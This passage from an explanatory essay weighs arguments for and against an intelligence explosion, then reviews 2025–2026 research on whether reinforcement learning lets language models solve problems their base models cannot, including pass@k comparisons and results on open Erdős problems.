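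The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers answered that the step to AI+ needs only a small, finite extension. He expects later machines to come up with new methods of their own.

### Methods that stop at the human level

Some methods of producing human-level intelligence are not extendible, meaning that they can work reliably but offer no obvious way to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers gives the example of reproduction, since parents don't have smarter children by having better sex. Genetic engineering might one day change this.

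Brain emulation is his other example. The first emulation of a person might be crude, and making it more accurate would then make it more intelligent. Once it behaved just like the original person, further accuracy would not make it any more intelligent. Emulation could still help indirectly, since fast emulations might do AI research or scientists might experiment by altering them, but the further gain in intelligence would have to come from some other method.

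Chalmers thinks most other methods would be extendible. Programmers can improve almost any program they have written. If people produced AI by machine learning, they could improve the learning algorithm or let it learn for longer. They could do the same with artificial evolution, which breeds programs by varying and selecting them. Premise 1 would also hold if the first AI were an emulation, provided it soon helped people find an extendible method.

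The case for direct programming is the weakest of these, because an improved program isn't always a more intelligent one. An expert system built from doctors' rules improves as programmers add more of what doctors know, but this source of improvement runs out when the doctors have nothing left to tell them. Chalmers himself doubts that direct programming will succeed.

Machine learning has a much better record, since researchers have improved the methods for building language models many times, though only across the levels of ability that models have reached so far. Learning to predict what people write does resemble the photocopier. If most people give the same wrong answer to a puzzle, a model trained this way should give it too, and a more accurate predictor will give it more often. AlphaZero's training rewarded winning instead of resemblance to human players, so there was no reason for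 its skill to level off where theirs does. Premise 1 is therefore most plausible for methods that can recognise and reward good performance without copying people.

### Whether people are already near a limit

An opponent of premise 1 could say that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers accepts that physics and computation must set some limit on intelligence, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to it. McDermott himself had remarked that it would be strange if the lowest level of intelligence needed for civilisation were also the highest possible, and Chalmers adds that it would be strange if the two were even close. Their guess is reasonable, though neither can say where the limit is.

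A weaker version of the objection is that people are at a local peak, where every small change to a mind like theirs makes it worse, even though much better minds exist further away. The knapsack problem from the drug experiment has such a peak. With a limit of 10 kg, a bag that holds only item A (6 kg) is worth 9. Adding B or C (5 kg and worth 7 each) breaks the limit, and swapping A for either of them lowers the value. Someone who starts with this bag, makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never reach the bag with B and C, which is worth 14.

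Chalmers replies that intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, and at a local peak every one of them has to lead downhill. If there were 100 independent directions, each with an even chance of leading down, the odds against a peak would be about 10^30 to 1. But this treats the human mind as a random point, when natural selection moves uphill and tends to end at peaks. A better answer is that natural selection favors reproductive success rather than intelligence itself, so a change that made people cleverer but also hungrier might lower their evolutionary fitness and still be an improvement to a designer.

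He also points out that designers can do what he calls "hill-leaping". Someone who notices that B and C together weigh exactly 10 kg can empty the bag and start again. The change from LSTMs to Transformers was closer to a leap than a small adjustment, and no one had to find a working network at every point in between.

Even if much better minds are possible, people might be unable to build them. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued, much as Allen and Greaves did, that designing a system more intelligent than a human requires a complete psychology of thinking. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution may take a route quite different from the brain's, and AlphaZero is evidence for this in the narrow field of chess. Evolution has no intelligence, yet it produced people, so a maker does not always have to be as intelligent as what it makes.

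The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little". He combined Chalmers's argument with Bostrom's simulation argument, which relies on the possibility that simulated people far outnumber ordinary ones. If superintelligence is likely, Prinz reasoned, then it probably exists already, and people today are probably living in one of its simulations. The simulation's creators would then probably destroy them before they could build a rival.

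Chalmers doubts the last step. He expects that superintelligent beings would leave most of their simulations running unobserved, as scientists do overnight, and collect the statistics afterwards. An unobserved simulation poses little danger to its creators, so they would have little reason to end it. In any case, destruction is a defeater, so Prinz's reasoning might lead people to expect never to get the chance to build AI+, but it gives them no reason to think they lack the ability.

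### The proportionality thesis

The extension argument goes only as far as AI+. To get from there to superintelligence, Chalmers relies on Good's chain of machines that design better machines. This requires each machine to be more intelligent than the last by at least some fixed ratio.

The ratio follows from the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If it is true, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can design another that is 10 per cent more intelligent again. Chalmers's argument doesn't require this to hold for every system or forever. It would be enough for this to hold for one type of machine over 100 generations or so.

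He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. In his example, a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total after many generations is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × ... ≈ 1.214

The table compares this with steady gains of 10 per cent, counting the first designer's intelligence as 1:

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
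|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.155 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.184 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.206 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.213 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.214 |

If each gain is half the previous one, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first designer. If that designer was one of the cleverest people alive, the result would still be AI+. Diminishing returns of this kind would therefore prevent an intelligence explosion but would still allow a machine to exceed its designers.

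Returns can also diminish without setting a ceiling. Suppose the first generation gains 10 per cent, the second 5 per cent, the third 3.3 per cent, and the nth 10/n per cent. Intelligence then grows without limit, but it takes about 620 generations to double. The outcome depends on how fast returns diminish, which is a fact about AI research that a definition cannot settle.

The thesis also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose three machines score 100, 110 and 121, a gain of 10 per cent each time. If we use the logarithms of those scores instead, which are 2, 2.041 and 2.083, the gains are only about 2 per cent and getting smaller, although the machines haven't changed. Chalmers acknowledges this and says that the scale has to agree well enough with intuitive ideas about intelligence, but few people have an intuition about what 10 per cent more intelligence would be.

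His positive evidence is brief. He says that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will hold up over many generations.

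Thorstad adds that the example treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. Chalmers could drop intelligence and state the thesis in terms of design ability, as his argument with the capacities G and H allows. But then Turing is an awkward example, because it isn't clear that the machines he designed had any design ability, and his own design ability may have been far above average, not just slightly. Both criticisms seem right.

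Chalmers also reports a parody that a teacher suggested to him at a talk in Berkeley. In it, people train a superteacher who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Since teachers also teach teachers, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect this to happen. Better training might not produce a superteacher, and one who was 10 per cent better might not produce pupils who were 10 per cent better, because a brain can learn only so much. AI designers have an advantage over teachers, since they can change the learner as well as the lessons. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish an intelligence explosion.

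Chalmers thinks that even if intelligence levelled off, greater speed and numbers might still produce something close to AI++. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project. But he had stipulated that speed alone doesn't count as intelligence, so this is a reason to expect powerful machines, not better thinking.

### Whether growth would last

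Thorstad questions the broader prediction that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He argues that rapid growth often flattens out. For example, a famous 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026. He therefore wants unusually strong evidence for a claim of such large growth. Some critics reply that economic growth has accelerated over the long run of history, so further acceleration wouldn't be so extraordinary.

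One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find once people have found the easy ones, just as fish become harder to catch in a pond that has already been fished. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18, and computer chips kept improving only because companies put far more people and money into the work. Thorstad argues that cleverer researchers would still face this problem, because the remaining discoveries are themselves harder to make.

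But he concedes that this may be no great threat to research that goes a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The concession matters for designers who want only to exceed their own intelligence. His examples concern sustained growth over many generations, and he grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence.

Another reason is bottlenecks. If designers make nine tenths of a program's work 1,000 times faster but can't speed up the rest, the whole program runs only about ten times faster. This version of the objection is about speed, and a better method, such as the Hungarian method, can remove the slow step. Bottlenecks in research are harder to avoid, because factories take time to build and someone has to mine the materials and generate the power.

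Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power produced at best linear growth in performance. The best chips now have 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, so anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware would have to say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent.

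That is a good argument against confusing hardware with quality, but whether growth is "linear" depends on the scale here too. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A steady rise in ratings is therefore exponential growth in odds. Neither side can infer how intelligence grows from a chart without first justifying its choice of scale.

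Defenders have responded by separating a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Tom Davidson and his co-author argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that AI could improve itself enough within a short time to matter for safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence on the strong version as mixed, but allows that returns to software research could be high enough for runaway growth.

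*Rebooting the singularity* assumes by default that twice as much effective compute provides twice as many AI researchers. In the discussion of it, one reader objected that identical copies would share the same blind spots, and that five instances of ChatGPT don't produce ideas five times as good. Davidson's co-author asked readers to imagine copying a talented researcher called Ava. A company that hires more engineers has to accept progressively weaker ones, whereas every copy would be as good as Ava and could retrain in a different specialism. These points may both be true. A thousand Avas might well do far more research than one, but they would make a smarter machine only if Ava's kind of thinking can discover how to build one.

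Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, tries to derive a limit from the mathematics of prediction. He models an intelligent system as one that gives each hypothesis a prior probability and then updates it by Bayes's rule as data arrives. The system could improve in these respects:

| What improves | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect update |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware |
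| Prior probabilities | The system can't improve them intelligently without data |
| Data | None, but it has to come from outside |

Benthall concludes that a system can't keep getting much better at prediction just by rewriting its own software. It also needs new data and hardware, which may become harder to acquire.

The limits are real, but the first may be extremely far away. For complicated problems, an exact update usually takes more calculation than any computer can do, so practical systems use approximations. A better approximation that uses the same amount of compute improves quality, and the model includes no estimate of how much further improvement is possible. The result also applies mainly to a sealed-off machine. Human designers can run experiments and buy computers, and so could a machine with a laboratory and a budget.

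### Two claims of proof

Some critics have tried to show mathematically that the project must fail. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord bases his argument on undecidable problems, which no Turing machine can solve. An example is the halting problem, the task of determining, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. A hypothetical machine that could solve it would belong to a higher computational class. Bringsjord argues that ordinary computers can never create a machine of that class, so AI can never lead to AI++. He also holds that people already belong to the higher class, which would put even human-level AI out of reach.

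This applies to Chalmers's argument only if superintelligence requires a higher class. Chalmers replies that intelligence varies enormously within the ordinary class. If people are no more than Turing machines, a mouse and Einstein are in the same class.

Chalmers also questions the claim that an ordinary machine couldn't create one of a higher class. The mathematics applies to a machine that only calculates. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can imitate, an AI that controls a laboratory might build a device that uses them. And if human intelligence depends on such processes, engineers might be able to use them too.

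Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that nothing physical belongs to the higher class, because current physics offers no way for any system, however exotic, to compute what a Turing machine can't. He thinks a more intelligent machine could still solve the same problems in far fewer steps, and that a gain in quality requires nothing more.

More recently, van Rooij and colleagues (2024) argued that producing human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast with the size of the problem for any computer to keep up. If they are right, machine learning couldn't produce a human-like AI for designers to make smarter.

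Michael Guerzhoy sets out van Rooij and colleagues' problem in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). A learner receives examples of situations paired with behaviours and has to produce a program, no longer than a given length, that picks a suitable behaviour in new situations more often than blind guessing would. The margin over guessing can be small, and the learner is allowed to fail much of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia theorem states that even this is intractable.

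The proof is a reduction. It shows that the learning problem is hard because a fast solution to it would also give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which is already known to be hard. Perfect-vs-Chance is roughly the problem of telling whether a short program could predict some data perfectly or whether none could beat guessing. Anyone with a fast learner could run it on the data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat guessing, the data was predictable.

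The theorem rules out a fast learner that succeeds whatever the source of the examples. Extending this result to human-like AI requires assuming that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst sources. Guerzhoy objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. For example, if the situations are messages and the correct behaviours are the same messages in an unbreakable code with a secret key, no fast learner will do better than guessing, but this has no bearing on how hard it is to learn to hold a conversation.

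The problem as stated is also not specific to people. If the situations were photographs and the behaviours were the names of animals, the same reasoning would seem to show that no program could learn to recognise a cat, yet programs can. Language models predict the next word of human writing far better than random guessing, so at least that part of human behaviour is not among the hardest sources.

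Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that predicting words is not the same as behaving like a person. That is fair, but a repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", and Guerzhoy considers this one of the main barriers to repairing it. The proof would also have to allow for the fact that every learning system favours some patterns over others, and may learn those quickly even if it fails on the rest. The theorem applies to universal learners, which AI developers don't need to build.

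### Recognising a smarter machine

A designer might build a smarter machine without being able to tell that it was smarter. Some results in mathematics seem to make this a serious problem. Rice's theorem shows, for example, that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether that program always finds the cheapest matching of workers to jobs. The same is true of any other property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, unless all programs have the property or none do.

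Alfonseca and colleagues used similar reasoning in 2021 to argue that nobody can guarantee control over intelligent machines in general. Fox replies that this reasoning doesn't apply to every trait people might care about. He distinguishes semantic traits, which depend only on what a machine computes, from syntactic traits, such as running time and memory use, which also depend on how it computes. Rice's theorem covers semantic traits, but some syntactic traits are easy to decide, such as whether a machine has exactly ten internal states.

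This helps a designer interested in quality, because quality depends on how much a system achieves with fixed resources. Anyone can run a program to find out whether it solves at least 900 of 1,000 given problems within a million steps each, and the step limit guarantees that the test will end. The test can't establish how the program would do on the infinitely many problems that weren't included.

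A designer would need a proof for that, and the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. Mathematicians have proved that the Hungarian method always finds an optimal matching, even though no procedure could check every possible program for the same ability. Designers free to choose which machine to build can look for one they can prove something about. Such proofs are much harder for a trained network, because nobody wrote down its workings.

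Evolution produced intelligence without recognising it, but a designer who searches deliberately has to recognise which candidates are smarter in order to keep them. Sometimes a weaker mind can easily check a stronger one's work. A manager who could never have invented the Hungarian method can still confirm that the assignment it finds is the cheapest. A ten-year research plan is far harder to judge, and a designer may have to wait the ten years to find out whether the machine that proposed it was any smarter.

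## Whether training lets AI models solve new problems

Software can quickly check the answer to a school mathematics problem by comparing it with the known one, and can check a short computer program by running it against tests. AI developers therefore use reinforcement learning on problems like these to train language models to reason, with the software marking each attempt right or wrong.

Models score much better after this training. They may have learned to reason in ways they couldn't before, or they may only be solving on the first attempt problems they would otherwise have solved on the fiftieth. In the second case, the training works much like faster hardware, and the models still can't solve any problem they couldn't have solved before with enough attempts.

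### Giving a model many attempts

Researchers try to tell which has happened by going back to the base model, the version from before the training, and giving it many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so for that problem

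pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem, and training turns it into a model that always solves 80 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% |
| 16 | 28% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 128 | 92% | 80% |

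With one attempt each, the trained model does far better than the base model, so it is smarter by the equal-resources test. With more time, the base model catches up at 80 attempts and then overtakes it, because training left the trained model unable to solve a fifth of the problems.

Picking out the right attempt from the base model's 128 requires a way to check them. A programmer could use a good set of tests, but a student with 128 different answers to an exam question would have no way to tell which was right.

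### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), against versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming problems and problems with diagrams.

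The researchers also tracked one model during its training. The share of training problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On a hard mathematics competition, base models could solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. The base model was also quite likely to write the same solutions as the trained model, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

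Pass@k does rise when a model learns from a better one. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, and it clearly outperformed its base model however many attempts both had. This makes it harder to argue that the measure simply favours base models. Their paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and much of the later research is a response to it.

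A right answer after hundreds of attempts could be a lucky guess. The hard competition, AIME, sets problems for strong American school students, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With 256 random guesses per problem, someone would guess the right answer to 23 per cent of the problems, or 92 per cent if they could first narrow each answer down to 100 candidates.

To check whether correct answers were guesses, Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5 per cent. On school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, leaving out one unclear case, the base model had a sound solution for five of six and the trained model for four of six. So some correct answers from both the base and trained models were guesses. The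 programming results are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

### The same gain without training

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's better solutions more likely, a different way of choosing among those solutions should have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method they call power sampling.

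A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write. Power sampling raises these probabilities to the fourth power and rescales them, which makes likely solutions much more likely. Suppose a model has only three possible solutions to a problem. One begins with "Let" and has a probability of 40 per cent, and two begin with "Since" and have 30 per cent each. Power sampling increases the probability of the "Let" solution to 61 per cent.

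The usual way to favour likely text, called low-temperature sampling, adjusts the probabilities one word at a time. With "Let" at 40 per cent and "Since" at 60 per cent, it would begin with "Since" about 84 per cent of the time, and starting with "Since" rules out the most likely solution. Power sampling avoids this by taking into account how likely the full solutions that could follow each opening word are.

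No computer can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model writes part of a solution, returns to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The procedure tends to keep the version to which the model assigns a higher probability. These steps are repeated ten times before the model extends the solution. On their mathematics problems, this takes about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer normally, but it needs no training or grading of the attempts.

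Karan and Du compared the results with those of models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table gives the percentage correct with one final answer per problem:

| | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| with power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| with reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
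| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| with power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| with reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, base | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| with power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| with reinforcement learning | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and did better on programming, which the training hadn't covered. Its huge lead on programming for Phi partly reflects a bad training run, since reinforcement learning barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Low-temperature sampling alone took Qwen2.5-Math from 49.6 to 69.0 per cent on mathematics, about three quarters of the gain from power sampling.

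Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AIME with Qwen3-4B. On the 2024 problems, ordinary sampling got 10.0 per cent right, power sampling 9.6 per cent and reinforcement learning 23.1 per cent. On the easier problems that Karan and Du had used, power sampling achieved only 18 to 27 per cent of the gain that reinforcement learning did, across three models. Karan and Du found a larger share, partly because Zhang and colleagues measured the gain from sampling at a fairly low temperature. But Karan and Du's own figures for the two Qwen models are still much higher, at 61 and 70 per cent, when measured from low-temperature sampling.

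Power sampling brings out ability in base models that ordinary sampling doesn't. But it didn't help on AIME, as it should have if reinforcement learning only favoured solutions that the base model was already likely to produce.

### Problems just out of reach

Language models are usually trained on so much text that nobody can tell which problems are new to them. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training small, 100-million-parameter models on data they fully controlled.

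The models first learned from artificial word problems, such as ones about animals in a zoo, that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses didn't help.

On problems of up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which is close to what Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, it could also raise pass@128, by up to 42 per cent. It did so reliably when the models trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. Training at this "edge of competence" also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard helped much less.

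In another experiment, the researchers varied how much of the models' early training text was about a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the models' skills to the second setting when simple problems about it made up 0.1 per cent or less of that text. At 1 per cent, the skills did transfer, even to problems of 20 operations.

The researchers think this reconciles the earlier results. Standard mathematics and programming problems resemble much of what real models have already read, so reinforcement learning can add little at high k. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from tiny models and artificial problems. The new ability was also modest, since the models learned to carry out longer chains of operations they already knew. Still, they went from almost never solving a problem to solving it within a feasible number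 of attempts, which is a gain in quality.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why problems that are too hard teach a model nothing. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training adjusts the model according to

(score − average score) / spread of scores

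where the average and spread cover all the attempts at that problem. If one attempt in eight is right, the average is 0.125 and the spread (the standard deviation) is 0.33. The right attempt gets about 2.6 and each wrong one gets about −0.4, so the model shifts towards the right one. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and nothing changes. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts 85 per cent of the time. AlphaZero escaped this difficulty by playing against itself, because one side won every decisive game, however badly both had played.

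Cai and colleagues got around it with help from a stronger model. They gave the model being trained 256 attempts at each problem, then picked ten problems it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten it never solved. They had the stronger model write solutions to these 20 problems, trained the weaker model on them, and then trained it further with ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times, measuring the weaker model's limits again each time.

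Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, reinforcement learning with help from a teacher raised pass@256 on three sets of competition mathematics by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Training that includes reinforcement learning can therefore increase the number of problems that models solve when given many attempts. But the teacher supplied what the models were missing, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model raises pass@k. The developer of the world's strongest model has no stronger model to teach it, so this method would work only if people could write the solutions.

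### What the training changes

Two analyses from autumn 2026 looked more closely at where the gains come from. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It used a second network to break this activity into recurring patterns, and kept the same patterns for every stage of training to track each one over time.

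The patterns that grew stronger were mostly associated with layout, such as the start of a new step or the symbols around a formula. Du and colleagues then added these patterns to the base model's activity without training it. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored. Most of the gain in this experiment therefore came from putting answers where the marking software could find them, rather than from better thinking.

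But the training had been short. When the researchers continued it for another 2,000 steps, accuracy ignoring format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which looks like a real improvement in reasoning. They also took 29 school arithmetic problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29, but its average success rate per attempt was already 23.5 per cent, so these problems were never far beyond its ability.

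Zhang and colleagues looked for where in the text the gain from training arises. They ran Qwen3-4B's base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems, comparing each model's most likely next token at every step. The base model supplied the token when the two matched, and the trained model supplied it when they differed. The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, but the share of correct answers rose from the base model's 10.0 per cent to 18.4 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent for the trained model alone.

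Some of this came from the word "Alright", with which the trained model usually began. Making the base model begin the same way raised its score to 13.2 per cent. The other choices were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at places chosen by a fixed rule lowered its score to 4.5 per cent. Training seems to have taught the model when to stop and check, as well as many less obvious choices of wording.

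A separate, larger set of attempts gave these results:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| The two combined | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

By 256 attempts the base model had caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the combination was ahead of both. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model but narrowly misses significance over the base model. The trained model's choices may therefore be better than its pass@256 suggests, because its answers are also much less varied, which reduces its successes when it has many attempts.

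### Whether pass@k marks a boundary

Yue and colleagues describe the base model as an upper bound on what reinforcement learning can reach, but this can hold only for a limited number of attempts, since almost any model would eventually write a correct solution. They acknowledge that even random tokens would do so after an astronomical number of attempts, and reply that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024. Where the bound falls therefore depends on how many attempts researchers allow. For Qwen3-4B, the trained model was 4.6 points ahead of the base model at 128 attempts, but the two were level at 256.

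A model can also be capable of every step in a solution without being able to find the solution. Suppose a proof depends on 20 decisions and the base model gets each one right a fifth of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is about 1 in 100 trillion, so no realistic number of attempts would produce the proof. If training raises its success rate on each decision to 95 per cent, it will find the proof more than a third of the time. The trained model can then solve a problem that the base model in practice could not, even though training added no new steps. Trying every matching and using the Hungarian method differ in the same way.

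If training lets a model solve new problems, the trained model should solve some that the base model never does. Yue and colleagues found very few such problems, which is their strongest evidence that training doesn't have this effect. But their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and they say that training on a larger scale, or with many rounds of interaction, might let models solve more new problems.

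Comparing models by number of attempts can also hide differences in computation. Zhang and colleagues' trained model wrote answers about twice as long as the base model's, so one of its attempts used as much computation as two by the base model. The trained model was still better for the same amount of computation, because the base model needed about four attempts to match its one, and someone would then have to pick out the right answer.

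### Frontier models on open problems

None of these studies compared a leading commercial model with its own base model. Researchers can at least use unsolved problems to test whether newer models can solve problems that older ones can't, because no model can have already read the answers.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published in September, reports a comparison of this kind. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, without internet access, and had to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step.

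| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 |

Astra disproved problem 74 with a counterexample, for $218, and proved problem 126 for $247. Each took about 15 hours. All the other attempts ran out of budget.

One success is enough to show that an AI model can solve an important open problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* makes the same point by calling earlier results of this kind an "existence proof". But two successes are poor evidence that one model is better than another, because if all five models were equally good, one model would still have both successes about one time in five.

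Repeated attempts are stronger evidence. Across all its attempts, some with larger budgets and a different setup, Astra solved problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four, each time for $271 or less. If the other models had each had a 50 per cent chance of solving each problem, all eight of their attempts would have failed only 0.4 per cent of the time. So Astra is very probably better than most of the others on these two problems at this price. The comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from reinforcement learning, since the models differ in size, data and much else.

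A model can also score zero despite having good ideas about a problem, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge task. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof in ordinary mathematical language was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems, raising its total from 2 to 5 of 68. Two of the three took three attempts each, and Astra solved the other in two of four attempts. This cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for Astra's original run.

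Epoch AI reports no such extra attempts for the other four models, but other cases suggest that older models can sometimes catch up. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that after GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve a different open problem, three other models could solve it some of the time. A blog post by thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, passes on a report that Sol and Fable both reproduced one of Astra's results from August 2026. Which model solves a problem first may depend partly on who thought to ask the question, and knowing that a problem has been solved is a useful hint.

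By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The list includes solutions found by any method and at any cost, so the total isn't a score for any model. It suggests that someone's methods could solve a good number of these problems, and that $300 and a single attempt were too little to show it.

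A direct test of whether older models can catch up would be to give GPT-5.6 Sol ten more attempts at each of the two problems that Astra solved in the original run. This would be fairly cheap, at most $6,000.

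## Raising human intelligence by practice and schooling

Practice nearly always makes people better at what they practise, but psychologists find it hard to tell whether it has improved anything else. Researchers face much the same problem when they compare a trained language model with its base model.

### Near and far transfer

Studying algebra may make geometry easier to learn. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, call this near transfer because the two subjects are closely related. Far transfer is improvement at something only loosely related to what a person practised. It would occur if studying algebra improved someone's Chinese.

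Practice or schooling would count as raising general intelligence only if it produced far transfer, which is improvement on problems unlike the ones studied. A pupil whose algebra lessons help only with geometry has learned some useful mathematics but is no better prepared for anything else.

Psychologists have had reason to expect far transfer to be rare since 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice carries over from one task to another only to the extent that the two share common elements. Algebra, for example, shares far more with geometry than with Chinese. Ninety years later, John Carroll reviewed attempts to raise intelligence and found very limited success, according to *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, 2013).

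### Practising memory

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. People with better working memory tend to reason better, and the two abilities share about half their variation. If working memory limits reasoning, training it might improve reasoning on every kind of problem.

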